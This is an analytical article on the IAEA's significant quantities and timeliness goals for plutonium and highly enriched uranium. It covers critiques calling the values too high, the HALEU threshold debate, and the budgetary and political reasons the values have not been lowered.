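How soon inspectors should notice a loss depends on the material's conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn it into weapon components. The IAEA uses these estimates to set its timeliness goals, the longest acceptable delays between a diversion and its detection:

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
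| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in unirradiated compounds, including fresh fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA may allow longer delays if a state has accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and broader access, and the agency has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

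Cochran found the one-month goal puzzling, because a state could finish its components well before the month ended. He thought the estimate of seven to ten days for metal was reasonable. By his estimate, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The IAEA requires only that a goal match the conversion time in order of magnitude, which it takes to mean within a factor of about three. Its inspection goals for plutonium and HEU were also stricter in 1983, at two to three weeks.

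Inspectors must act quickly to catch a state that takes a large amount of material at once, but a rough measurement is enough. Catching a state that takes a little at a time requires accurate measurements, though inspectors can wait longer for them because the state needs months to collect an SQ. Even checks that are meant to be quick can be slow. In the 1990s, preparing samples at a reprocessing plant, shipping them to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and analysing them could take up to three months.

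### Would half the SQ mean twice the inspections?

At most sites, halving the SQ would add work to each inspection, such as testing 44 cans instead of 25, without making inspections more frequent. The timeliness goals depend on the form of the material, so a store with 100 kg of plutonium oxide needs a check every month whether the SQ is 8 kg or 4 kg. The Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that a lower SQ generally affects the intensity of inspections, while shorter deadlines affect their frequency.

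It noted an exception for sites that hold less than one SQ under the old value and more than one under the new. Under rules that the IAEA introduced in 1993, inspectors visited a site with less than one SQ of direct-use material four times a year if such sites together held more than half an SQ in that state, and once a year otherwise. Halving the SQ could therefore more than double the visits to a small site. Suppose a state's only plutonium is 5 kg of oxide in one laboratory. With an SQ of 8 kg, the laboratory would have four visits a year. With an SQ of 4 kg, it would hold more than one SQ and come under the monthly deadline, which would triple the visits. If the laboratory held 3 kg, visits would go from one a year to four.

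The supposition comes closest to the truth at bulk-handling plants, but for inventories rather than visits. If the measurement error stays at 1%, halving the goal means halving the plutonium in each accounting period, which requires about twice as many periods. A plant that reprocesses 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium. It would need four inventories a year to meet an 8 kg goal within each period and seven to meet a 4 kg goal. Four is the most that the IAEA considered practical. Even seven would not reveal a diversion spread over the whole year, because the measurement errors add up along with the losses.

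INFCIRC/153 limits the number of days inspectors may spend on routine inspection at a plant, and this limit does not depend on the SQ. For a reprocessing plant, it is 30 times the square root of the annual plutonium throughput in kilograms, or about 850 person-days a year for the 100-tonne plant and 2,400 for one like Rokkasho. At the larger plant, that is enough to keep two inspectors on site around the clock, with some days left over. A lower SQ would give inspectors more to do within the same limit.

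Quantity has one indirect link to deadlines, through conversion time. Cochran pointed out that much lower SQs could significantly change the estimated conversion times, presumably because a state can process a smaller amount faster. If the IAEA shortened its deadlines to match, inspectors would have to come more often. But the agency already allows a month for material that a state could convert in ten days, so a slightly shorter conversion time would not oblige it to change its deadlines.

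### How often the IAEA has met its goals

The IAEA has often fallen short of the existing goals. In 1979 it carried out only 39% of the routine inspection effort it had agreed with states, and in 1981 only about 54%. It fully attained 27% of its inspection goals in 1979, and 60% of those for material directly usable in weapons. By 1984 these shares had risen to 53% and 71%. At major facilities, attainment rose from 63% in 1986 to 81% in 1990, then fell to 69% in 1992, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1993 inspectors fully met the timeliness goal for direct-use material at only 63% of the sites that held any.

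Results were better by 2000. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, reproduces figures from the IAEA's annual safeguards reports. In 2000, inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with direct-use material and the timeliness goal at 85%. They fully met the quantity goal at three of the four reprocessing plants and six of the nine enrichment plants.

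In these percentages, the quantity goal counts as attained when inspectors complete a list of prescribed checks, such as examining records, counting items and taking samples. Completing the list does not prove that they could have detected the loss of 8 kg. This is why IAEA specialists could say in 1993 that the difficulties at reprocessing plants had not prevented them from attaining their goals, while admitting that the technical credibility of safeguards there needed to improve. Inspectors may miss a goal because a camera failed or a sample arrived late, so a missed goal is not evidence of a diversion. A later inventory usually settled the matter.

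A lower SQ would probably have reduced these percentages, since it would have required more checks without providing more inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that a lower SQ would make the IAEA's goals harder to meet, especially at bulk-handling plants, and that the agency would report more often that it could not rule out a diversion, even where none had occurred. Changes in attainment have since become harder for outsiders to follow. The IAEA's report for 2010 no longer separated quantity from timeliness or gave results for direct-use material, and its report for 2015 contained no attainment figures, according to FDD.

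## The case that the values are too high

In August 1994 two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, asked the IAEA to cut its SQs for direct-use material to about an eighth. Plutonium and uranium-233 would fall from 8 kg to 1 kg, and HEU from 25 kg of uranium-235 to 3 kg. That summer German authorities had seized nuclear material that smugglers had apparently brought out of Russia. One deal reportedly involved 4 kg of plutonium, which was half an SQ under the IAEA's values and would be four SQs under the proposed ones.

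### The argument for 1 kg

The IAEA's 8 kg goes back to an estimate for a 20-kiloton warhead, but Cochran and Paine count a one-kiloton weapon as a bomb. Paine said such a weapon in a city centre would cause severe blast damage over roughly 40 blocks, and that fire and radiation would probably kill many thousands more people. The IAEA's definition of an SQ sets no minimum yield, so Cochran and Paine are applying it as it stands on this point.

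Cochran and Paine also reject the assumption that a bomb-maker would be unskilled. Safeguards cover every non-nuclear-weapon state, including highly industrialised ones such as Japan and Germany, and they argue that the key technical information is now in the open literature. They conclude that the IAEA should assume any state has access to advanced techniques.

The case for lower values also rests on two premises about the margin of safety. The first is that a state could take a little material from each of several plants, so an SQ should be considerably smaller than the amount one weapon needs. The second is that raising the value to allow for manufacturing losses is imprudent, because a state can recover much of the lost material.

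The values they propose do not follow from the first of these two premises, which would require cutting the SQs further, to "considerably less" than one weapon's worth. Their lowest estimate for a one-kiloton weapon is 1 kg of plutonium, the same as their proposed SQ. For HEU, their lowest estimate is 2.5 kg of uranium, which is less than their proposed SQ of 3 kg of uranium-235.

Their estimates depend on the yield and on the builder's technical capability:

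| Yield | Capability | Weapons-grade plutonium | HEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | Low | 3 kg | 8 kg |
| 1 kiloton | High | 1 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | Low | 6 kg | 16 kg |
| 20 kilotons | High | 3 kg | 5 kg |

Only a few points behind these figures correspond to real explosions. The Nagasaki bomb, which used 6.1 kg of plutonium and yielded 20 kilotons, fixes the low-capability estimate. For the smaller amounts, Cochran and Paine rely on an American test series of early 1951. They report that one test used about 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and another about 5 to 6 kg of HEU, and that each yielded about a kiloton. Their source is a working paper that Cochran co-wrote for the NRDC, not a government publication.

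They estimated the rest themselves. Cochran told the *New York Times* that he had relied on his own calculations, a close reading of government documents, and conversations with weapon experts who would not let him name them. Nobody outside the weapons laboratories can check such work properly. The report also gives two different ranges for the HEU needed for one kiloton, 2 to 7 kg in its text and 2.5 to 8 kg in its table. A discrepancy this small hardly affects the case against 25 kg, but it suggests that nobody should read much into the difference between 1 kg and 1.5 kg.

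Cochran and Paine illustrate the effect of their proposal with an imaginary fuel plant. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in its equipment, and the operator can measure this residue to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, roughly the present SQ. With an SQ of 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it in the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the operator to stop the plant and clean it out.

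The amount of plutonium assumed per bomb also changes estimates of arsenals. In 1994 the CIA believed that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs by the usual rule of thumb. The NRDC thought the same amount might be enough for five or more if the North Koreans used better techniques.

### Official figures

Several official figures are also lower than the IAEA's:

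| Figure | Plutonium | HEU, as uranium-235 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg | Detecting diversion by a state |
| US acknowledgment | 4 kg | None given | Stating what is enough for a weapon |
| Strictest level of security | 2 kg | 5 kg | Preventing theft |
| Cochran and Paine's proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg | Detecting diversion by a state |

The most direct evidence against 8 kg is the American figure of 4 kg. By 1995 US classification policy allowed Department of Energy experts to acknowledge that 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a weapon. The *Wall Street Journal* described this as a new, lower estimate by the department. If Cochran and Paine's account is right instead, 4 kg is the amount that officials may mention in public, and the true minimum could be smaller. Manufacturing losses cannot easily explain the gap between 4 kg and the SQ, since a state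 would have to lose half of its 8 kg.

The 2 kg figure comes from rules against theft. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear plants in the United States, applies its strictest security once a site holds a "formula quantity", which it calculates by adding up the different materials:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

Only the uranium-235 in HEU counts towards the total. A site reaches the limit with 2 kg of plutonium, 5 kg of uranium-235, or a combination such as 1 kg of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225, start the strictest category at the same 2 kg and 5 kg for unirradiated material. So the IAEA advises governments to guard 2 kg of plutonium as strictly as any larger amount, while its inspectors plan to detect the loss of 8 kg.

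The American rules give Cochran and Paine less support than they first appear to. The Department of Energy, which has its own system, sets the limit for plutonium at 2 kg in metal and other forms that are easy to turn into a weapon, but at 6 kg in high-grade solutions and oxides. For HEU in high-grade solutions and oxides, the limit is 20 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors at bulk-handling plants mostly deal with solutions and powders, for which the department's limits are only 20–25% below the IAEA's SQs.

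Theft rules use smaller amounts for good reasons. A fence and guards protect 2 kg about as well as 8 kg, so a low limit adds little cost at a site that already has them, but a low SQ requires more precise measurements at bulk-handling plants. Guards also have to stop a thief on the spot, and a gang can combine material stolen from two sites.

None of these reasons concerns how much plutonium a bomb requires. A state should need less than a thief, because it has better engineers and laboratories. Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, three specialists at an American nonproliferation research centre, make the same point about HEU in their blog post *Significant Quantities Rant* (2012). They write that China could build a bomb with much less HEU than a terrorist group would need for a crude one, and they find Cochran and Paine's case for a lower SQ convincing, at least in some contexts. The difference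 between 2 kg and 8 kg may be a sensible way to divide effort between guards and inspectors, but it does not show that a state needs 8 kg.

### Too high from the start

Cochran and Paine argue that the SQ was already too high when the IAEA adopted it in 1977, because American designers had learned to make bombs with less material by the late 1940s and early 1950s. In 2021 Cochran told Al Jazeera, for its article *Iran nuclear deal*, that the values had been obsolete "for 70 years or so". By that estimate, they were out of date about 16 years before the UN experts published the 8 kg figure and 26 years before the IAEA adopted it.

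A 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, supports this. Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* describes the memorandum, which considered how much enriched uranium the country could safely export. Hafstad took one kiloton as the smallest yield that mattered, as Cochran and Paine did forty years later. He estimated that about 2 kg of fully enriched uranium could produce it, which is close to Cochran and Paine's lowest estimate for HEU, 2.5 kg. Brown and Glaser calculate that the IAEA's 25 kg is 4 to 12 times as much uranium-235 as Hafstad's estimates, depending on the enrichment.

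American officials nevertheless backed the higher values in 1977. On 23 October that year, the State Department sent its embassies a cable proposing detection goals of 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for more highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for the rest. The following February, two NRC officials, Shea and Smith, told their commissioners that the proposals came mainly from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and that "no formal study or analyses" lay behind them (*US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, 1978).

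The informal group that had worked on the goals included the Department of Energy, which makes the country's nuclear weapons, so the group could have drawn on the relevant knowledge. It is unclear whether anyone asked for it. It is also unclear whether the cable influenced SAGSI's recommendation or merely repeated it. The NRC's staff did warn that setting any number might lead people to think smaller losses were of no concern.

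The IAEA defends the values on the grounds that the SQ concerns a state's first device. The tests of 1951 do not refute this, because the United States had been building bombs for six years by then. Hafstad's estimate also reflects the knowledge of an experienced nuclear power. He thought that a country holding the most uranium his limits allowed would still need "the utmost ingenuity" to make a one-kiloton weapon from it.

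Cochran and Paine have two answers. First, they estimate that 3 kg of plutonium would have produced a yield of about one kiloton even with 1945 technology. A state that had never tested a bomb could not be sure of getting that yield. But if the estimate is roughly right, the SQ is too high even for a state building its first bomb, because a weaker bomb needs less plutonium whatever the builder's skill.

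Their other answer is that fifty years of published information have put later techniques within reach of many more states. This part of the problem did grow with time. In 1967 it was reasonable to assume that a newcomer would need about as much plutonium as the United States had used in 1945, at least for a bomb of the same power. That assumption weakened as the knowledge spread, although the physics and the smallest workable amounts did not change.

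### Which smaller number?

In 1994, newspapers asked several weapons experts about the proposal. The experts disagreed more about what should replace 8 kg than about whether it was too high. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the SQ cut to "at least" 4 kg, and perhaps somewhat lower, if it was to represent a hazardous amount. William Quirk of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory thought a cut to 4, 2 or 1 kg probably made sense if it was economically feasible. Theodore Taylor, a former bomb designer at Los Alamos, praised the NRDC for publishing the lower figures.

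Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos in the 1950s and 1960s, called the announcement of a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". He agreed that sophisticated designers could build a weapon with less material but doubted that terrorists could. His doubt is relevant to the smuggling cases that had prompted the publicity, but it has little bearing on the SQ, which is meant for governments that can employ sophisticated designers.

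Garwin's position is the easiest of these to defend from public evidence, because the US government has acknowledged that 4 kg is enough for a bomb. The case for 1 kg requires trusting Cochran's calculations and the skill of an inexperienced state. But if the IAEA read its own definition strictly, it would have to choose the lower number, because it would have to rule out a bomb made from any smaller amount.

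Later critics have added more about the effects of small weapons than about how much material they require. In 2021 the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group in Washington, called the SQs "dangerously obsolete". According to Al Jazeera, the center found that 3 kg of plutonium or 8 kg of HEU would suffice for a crude one-kiloton device, the same amounts Cochran and Paine had given for a builder of low capability. The center added a simulation of such a device exploding at ground level in five Middle Eastern cities. The simulated deaths ranged from 82,000 in Riyadh to 353,000 in Cairo with most people outdoors, and from 32,000 to 146,000 with most people sheltering indoors.

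The centre concluded that a one-kiloton bomb could kill about as many people as the Nagasaki bomb did. The comparison assumes very densely populated cities and a ground-level explosion, which causes far more fallout than one high in the air, as at Nagasaki. The finding is still a good reason not to disregard small bombs. Henry Sokolski, the centre's director, wanted the IAEA to cut the SQs by more than half and inspect at least twice as often. Smaller SQs would not require this increase in inspections at most sites. The IAEA replied that its other measures already allow it to detect smaller diversions.

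A Korean simulation from the same year makes a weaker case. Woo, Lee and Ryu (2021), in *Reconsideration of Significant Quantity (SQ) for Pu*, compared weapons of different yields and accuracy. A 10-kiloton weapon that typically missed by 10 m destroyed its target as effectively as a 500-kiloton weapon that typically missed by 100 m. They argue that states are now more interested in low-yield weapons, which need less plutonium, and that the IAEA should therefore lower the SQ.

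But the 8 kg figure was for a 20-kiloton weapon, not a 500-kiloton one. By Cochran and Paine's figures, a state that settled for 10 kilotons would save only 0.5 to 1 kg of plutonium. A state building its first bomb is also unlikely to have a missile that can hit within 10 m of its target.

### Errors in both directions

Some of the values may be too strict. Moore cites a 2016 article by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, who compared the SQs with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the IAEA might be under-regulating some materials and losing efficiency by requiring disproportionately tight accounting for others.

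The SQ is probably too strict for uranium at the bottom of the HEU range. One SQ contains 25 kg of uranium-235 whether the uranium is enriched to 20% or 90%, although material at 20% is much harder to use in a weapon. In 2012 Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues complained that officials and journalists made this worse by treating 25 kg of HEU at any enrichment as enough for a bomb. An Israeli general had said that Iran's 100 kg of uranium at 20% would be enough for up to four weapons if Iran enriched it further. That uranium contained only 20 kg of uranium-235, less than one SQ.

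The White House had apparently made the same mistake when it announced the removal of more than 400 kg of HEU from various countries, "enough for 16 nuclear bombs". Sixteen is 400 divided by 25. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues assumed an average enrichment of 36%, which gives 144 kg of uranium-235, or fewer than six SQs.

As a better measure of danger they suggest the effective kilogram, another IAEA unit. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

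- One SQ at 90% enrichment is about 27.8 kg of uranium, or 27.8 × 0.9² = 22.5 effective kilograms.
- One SQ at 20% enrichment is 125 kg of uranium, or 125 × 0.2² = 5 effective kilograms.

By this measure, the SQ is four and a half times stricter at 20% than at 90%. The paper also gives critical masses of about 400 kg of uranium at 20% and 28 kg at 90%.

Whether the SQ overstates the danger of 20% uranium depends on whether the state can enrich it further. A state without an enrichment plant would have to build a weapon from the material as it is, so 25 kg of uranium-235 is probably too strict a threshold for it. A state with a plant can enrich the material further and lose little of the uranium-235. Cochran's later calculation implies that 125 kg of uranium at 20% would yield about 26.5 kg at 93.5%, which contains almost exactly 25 kg of uranium-235. The value is therefore reasonable for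 a country like Iran, which could enrich uranium on a large scale before the bombing, if one accepts 25 kg for weapons-grade uranium.

### The line at 20%

For uranium enriched to just below 20%, the IAEA's goals for indirect-use material may be too loose. The 20% line between direct-use and indirect-use material comes from American export policy, and the person who drew it did not intend it to be used on its own.

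When Hafstad wrote his memorandum, the United States wanted to supply research reactors to other countries with fuel "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined the phrase. According to Brown and Glaser, he proposed two limits. He considered uranium enriched to 10% or less safe in any amount. Between 10% and 20%, he considered it acceptable only if the total in any one country stayed below the amount needed for a one-kiloton weapon, which he put at 31 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment. He seems to have gone as high as 20% because such fuel would not greatly reduce a reactor's performance or raise its cost.

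The limit on weight did not last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, but American companies sold larger ones whose cores held 20 to 30 kg of uranium enriched to 20%. A country that refuelled such a reactor would exceed its limit. In 1958 the United States abandoned the restriction on enrichment as well and began to export weapons-grade uranium. It had exported almost 18 tonnes by 1978.

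When the United States moved back towards low-enriched fuel in 1978, it revived the 20% enrichment line without the limit on weight. Two years later, an international study led by the IAEA described 20% as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons. Today one SQ of uranium enriched to just under 20% is about 375 kg, twelve times Hafstad's limit for any one country.

Hafstad's 31 kg is also far below the 400 kg critical mass that Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues give for the same enrichment. But he was estimating the least material that a very skilled designer could use. His figure is therefore more relevant to a safeguards definition based on what cannot be excluded, though it is a rough estimate and he trusted his method less at low enrichments.

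American officials still disagreed about the enrichment line in 1977. In its cable, the State Department preferred to start the stricter category at 10% but was willing to accept 20%. The NRC's staff wanted 20%, to match domestic rules, and complained that the cable gave no reason for the lower figure. According to Shea and Smith, the staff also thought the 75 kg goal for low-enriched uranium was disproportionately small compared with the HEU goal, which suggests that they considered it too strict.

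This old disagreement matters again because of new reactor designs. Power reactors today use fuel enriched to less than 5%, but many proposed small reactors would need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10% and 20%. In June 2024 five specialists, including Garwin, Lyman and the physicist Frank von Hippel, argued in the journal *Science* that a state could make weapons directly from HALEU. Lyman's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, said in the press release *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) that this contradicted a widely held assumption. Their conclusion also contradicts the IAEA's classification of HALEU as indirect-use material.

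The American Nuclear Society did not accept the conclusion. Its *Open letter to Science* (2024) acknowledged that the subject was important, but Salem reported in *ANS blasts Science over weaponizable HALEU story* that the society was "unconvinced" that HALEU could lead to a surge in proliferation. Whether it could is a separate question from whether the material can be used in a weapon, and depends partly on how well governments protect and inspect the fuel.

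In January 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, said it was completing plans to ask the National Academies to study the risks. The agency's head noted that the risks depend on the type of reactor and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

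Lyman then used the declassified 1977 cable to argue for an urgent international review of reactors that need such fuel. He made the case in *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel* (2025), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The cable shows that the US government once favoured a 10% line, but it contains no technical argument for one, so Hafstad's memorandum is better evidence on weapon use.

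If the IAEA lowered the threshold for high-enriched uranium from 20% to 10%, a store with 375 kg of fresh fuel enriched to just under 20% would go from one SQ to three. Inspectors would have to check it every month instead of once a year.

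## Why the values were never lowered

In 1994 the IAEA gave two different reasons for leaving the SQs unchanged, along with different accounts of who sets them. Kyd, the spokesman, cited what the member states were willing to pay for. Pellaud, in his letter to Cochran and Paine, cited the repeated reviews, which he said had considered the mass of material, its isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards.

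Of Pellaud's four factors, only cost has no effect on how much material a bomb requires, and the definition of an SQ doesn't mention cost. Reviewers who consider cost can sensibly keep a number they believe is wrong. Pellaud did not say whether any of the factors favored changing the values or keeping them, so his letter leaves open whether the reviewers thought 8 kg was correct.

Kyd's admission that the estimates were too high is less clear-cut than it appears, because the *Wall Street Journal* paraphrased it. The paper quoted only a narrower remark, that countries with sophisticated weapons skills could make a bomb with less material, which the IAEA had already conceded in 1983. Still, three weeks later Pellaud had the chance to defend 8 kg as the right amount and did not.

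### The reviews

Pellaud gave no dates for the earlier reviews. The clearest evidence of one is from 1990, when Director General Hans Blix asked the nuclear-weapon states whether the IAEA should revise its definitions. He received no response, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. That June, Tony Baldry, a British energy minister, told the UK Parliament that the IAEA's member states, including the United Kingdom, accepted the definition of an SQ. He referred his questioner to the agency's glossary and did not discuss whether the amounts were still right.

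SAGSI, whose job included making sure the values stayed valid, drew up inspection guidelines in 1988 and 1989 and reviewed all of the IAEA's detailed inspection criteria in 2003–4. Carlson, who chaired the later review, recalls that the group emphasised remote monitoring, unpredictable inspections and closer cooperation with national authorities. He does not mention a change to the SQs, but the group may have discussed one, and its reports are confidential.

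SAGSI's role has also always been partly practical and political. Under its terms of reference, it must take available resources into account when it recommends improvements, and Carlson values it as a "reality check for what Member States will accept". A group with that role could have concluded that a bomb needs less than 8 kg and still advised against a change.

The best-documented review came after the 1991 Gulf War exposed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Inspectors had been checking the country's declared material while the programme went on elsewhere. Pellaud and Hooper recount in the IAEA's journal that SAGSI recommended reforms in April 1993 and that the agency launched Programme 93+2 in July. The name refers to the two years it had to produce proposals before the 1995 NPT conference.

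The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1994), a progress report dated 29 August, describes the part that dealt with the SQs. Staff were to work out how the cost of safeguards would vary with the SQ, the timeliness goals and the probability of detection, using a range of values for each. Alongside this, they were considering the "technical cases" for three changes:

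- a different SQ for plutonium
- a different timeliness goal for plutonium and HEU in metal form
- different conversion times and timeliness goals for natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium.

The list did not include the 25 kg value for HEU, although Cochran and Paine had asked for it to be cut by about the same proportion.

A lower plutonium SQ would have met none of the programme's criteria for including a measure. A measure qualified if it might save money without weakening safeguards, help to find undeclared activities, or improve cooperation with national authorities, information handling or staff training. A lower SQ would have made the checks on declared material more demanding and more expensive.

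The idea nevertheless remained in the proposals that Blix sent to the Board in February 1995, reprinted in the IAEA's 1995 report of the same title. They include "adjustments" to timeliness goals, SQs and other parameters "to reflect technical developments and fuel cycle practices", which could mean tightening or relaxing them. The proposals also suggest relaxing some timeliness goals once the IAEA is confident that a state has no secret enrichment or reprocessing plant, and include a forecast that the whole package would change the agency's costs very little.

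The plutonium value stayed at 8 kg. It is unclear what the conclusion of the technical case for changing it was, or whether officials rejected that case on technical grounds or because of the expense. The IAEA detailed the programme's work in background papers, which it gave to member states on request.

### Arguments that 8 kg is right

The main defence of the figure, that a first-time builder needs more plutonium, weakened when the United States acknowledged that 4 kg is enough. The acknowledgment came in a Department of Energy bulletin of 8 February 1994, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, which applies the 4 kg figure "hypothetically" to one explosive made of plutonium or uranium-233. The bulletin does not specify how skilled the builder must be, so a defender could still argue that a beginner needs twice as much. But the IAEA cannot easily rule out a bomb made from an amount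 that the United States has publicly called sufficient.

The 8 kg value covers both weapons-grade plutonium and plutonium from power reactors, so it has to suit the weapons-grade material, which is easier to use. This weakens another defence suggested by Pellaud's reference to isotopic composition, that a builder might need somewhat more plutonium if it came from a power reactor.

Pellaud also argued that detection is "a continuum" and that inspectors have some chance of noticing the loss of any amount. This is true, and at a store the chance can be considerable. If inspectors test 25 of 100 one-kilogram cans, as the 8 kg goal requires, they have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of noticing that four cans are dummies and a 25% chance of noticing that one is.

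But the same argument would justify any threshold. Inspectors who planned to detect a loss of 16 kg would also have some chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. The argument is also weak for the largest reprocessing plants, where even the loss of a full SQ hardly raises the chance of an alarm.

### Secrecy about weapons

The silence that met Blix's request points to a different kind of obstacle, the IAEA's lack of its own weapons expertise. Charles Ferguson's article *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* (2008), published in a science policy journal, explains that the agency lacks access to weapon design information and does not want non-nuclear-weapon states to obtain it. The few weapons experts it can call on come from the nuclear-weapon states. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that without new guidance from those states the IAEA "had no basis to revise" its definitions.

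That claim is too strong. The Office of Technology Assessment traces the existing values to information that the nuclear-weapon states supplied in the mid-1960s, but the plutonium and HEU figures came from the Swedish study behind the UN report, and Sweden had no nuclear weapons. The UN's experts, some of them from nuclear-weapon states, gave the figures some authority by approving them. Still, the IAEA had once been willing to use an estimate from outside the weapons laboratories, and by 1994 other such estimates were available.

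Weapons experts told the *New York Times* in 1994 that disinformation had probably skewed the safeguards rules, because governments wanted would-be bomb-makers to think that building a bomb was harder than it is. The newspaper did not name the experts or cite any document supporting their claim.

Secrecy cannot explain much of why the plutonium SQ was not lowered after February 1994, when the bulletin declassified the 4 kg figure. The US Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, responded to Cochran and Paine by asking her experts to review the issue and promising to "move forward quickly to open a dialogue". The Office of Technology Assessment thought the declassified figure might make it easier for the United States to discuss a lower SQ with the IAEA. The plutonium SQ is still the same thirty-two years later. Secrecy may have mattered longer for HEU, since the bulletin gave no equivalent amount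 of uranium-235.

### What a lower value would cost

Kyd's main argument was that the IAEA's bill for inspecting nuclear facilities "could easily double" if the agency had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels. In 1994 it spent $68 million a year on inspections and had 200 inspectors for some 1,000 facilities in 60 countries.

No finished study supported that estimate. Six days after the article appeared, the IAEA reported that it did not know well enough what its current values cost or how that cost would change if the values did. It explained that the cost of a lower SQ was harder to estimate than that of a stricter timeliness goal. A stricter timeliness goal could mean more visits, and the agency knew roughly what a visit cost. But a lower SQ could mean more work during each visit, and the cost of that work depended on the price of individual measurements, which differed from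 plant to plant. Pellaud's reviewers had therefore considered cost without a reliable figure for it.

Kyd's guess was plausible, though. He was responding to a proposal to cut the SQs to about an eighth of their existing values, and at that level the inspectors in the example above would have to test 90 cans instead of 25. Staff made up 60% of safeguards costs, and travel and equipment 13% each. Lower SQs would add a lot to the staff's work but little to their travel, because most sites would not need more visits.

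In December 2025 Moore made a much stronger claim, that halving the plutonium value to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, with a "huge impact" on funding. Kyd had expected the budget to double if the SQ were cut to an eighth. Moore called the IAEA "chronically underfunded" and said this made the SQ a politically charged issue among member states. He gives no figures, and his estimate does not fit the IAEA's rules, under which the frequency of inspections depends mainly on the form of the material, so he has probably overstated the cost. His account is better evidence that people close to the subject still see the question as one of money.

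The sums were small for the governments concerned. The United States, the largest contributor, paid just over a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. In 1994 its assessed share of the safeguards programme was $18.9 million. If the programme had doubled and the shares had stayed the same, the United States would have paid about $19 million a year more.

Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress, identified the additional resources that a lower SQ would require as "a major cause" of American reluctance to press for one. This is the most direct evidence available about any government's motive.

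### Budgets that hardly grew

A small increase was difficult to obtain because governments had agreed to hold the IAEA's safeguards budget to zero real growth from 1985, so it could rise only with inflation. The Board approved a modest increase for 1992, but the money never arrived because the former Soviet Union paid nothing that year. The United States argued that the rule should allow extra money for tasks the IAEA could not refuse, such as inspecting newly declared plants, but it failed to persuade the other members. It also regularly paid its own dues late because its budget year did not match the agency's.

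Safeguards also competed for funding with technical assistance, the help in using nuclear technology that many developing countries want from the IAEA. These countries expected any increase in safeguards funding to be matched by an increase for assistance. A lower SQ could therefore have cost governments considerably more than the added inspections. In 1994 the United States gave $14.6 million in voluntary contributions to the assistance fund and $9.4 million to improve safeguards.

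Ferguson reports that the safeguards budget roughly doubled between 1984 and 2004, to about $105 million including voluntary contributions, while the amount of nuclear explosive material to inspect grew almost sixfold and the number of facilities handling it nearly tripled. The money available per kilogram fell by about two thirds, and by more after inflation. This gave the IAEA good reason not to set itself a stricter target.

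Governments lifted the restriction in 2003, which allows a rough test of how much it mattered. By 2006 the safeguards budget had reached $125.5 million, including $10.5 million in voluntary contributions. Without adjusting for inflation, that was 85% more than in 1994 and close to the doubling Kyd had mentioned, but the SQs did not change.

The test is not conclusive, because the IAEA also had additional material to safeguard and new duties, which could easily have used up the money. Ferguson considered the increase inadequate, and IAEA staff thought an outside panel might recommend a tenfold rise. But the IAEA did not lower the SQ after the freeze ended, so the freeze cannot be the whole explanation.

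### Plants that could not meet a tighter goal

According to Cochran and Paine, another stated reason for keeping the old values was that some plants could not meet even the existing standard. A lower SQ would have made this harder to ignore. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that conventional accountancy could not reliably detect the loss of one SQ a year at a reprocessing plant that handled much more than about 100 tonnes of spent fuel annually. If measurement errors grow in proportion to plant size, an SQ of 4 kg would lower that limit to about 50 tonnes, and an SQ of 1 kg would lower it to about 12.

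Japan had the most at stake because in 1995 it was the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT with a reprocessing plant that produced significant amounts of separated plutonium. That plant, at Tokai, had a capacity of about 90 tonnes a year, which was just inside the limit but would have been well outside it with an SQ of 4 kg. The IAEA would then have had to rely on other methods whose value it could not quantify, or admit that it could not safeguard the plant to its own standard. Japan was also building Rokkasho, which was nearly nine times as large.

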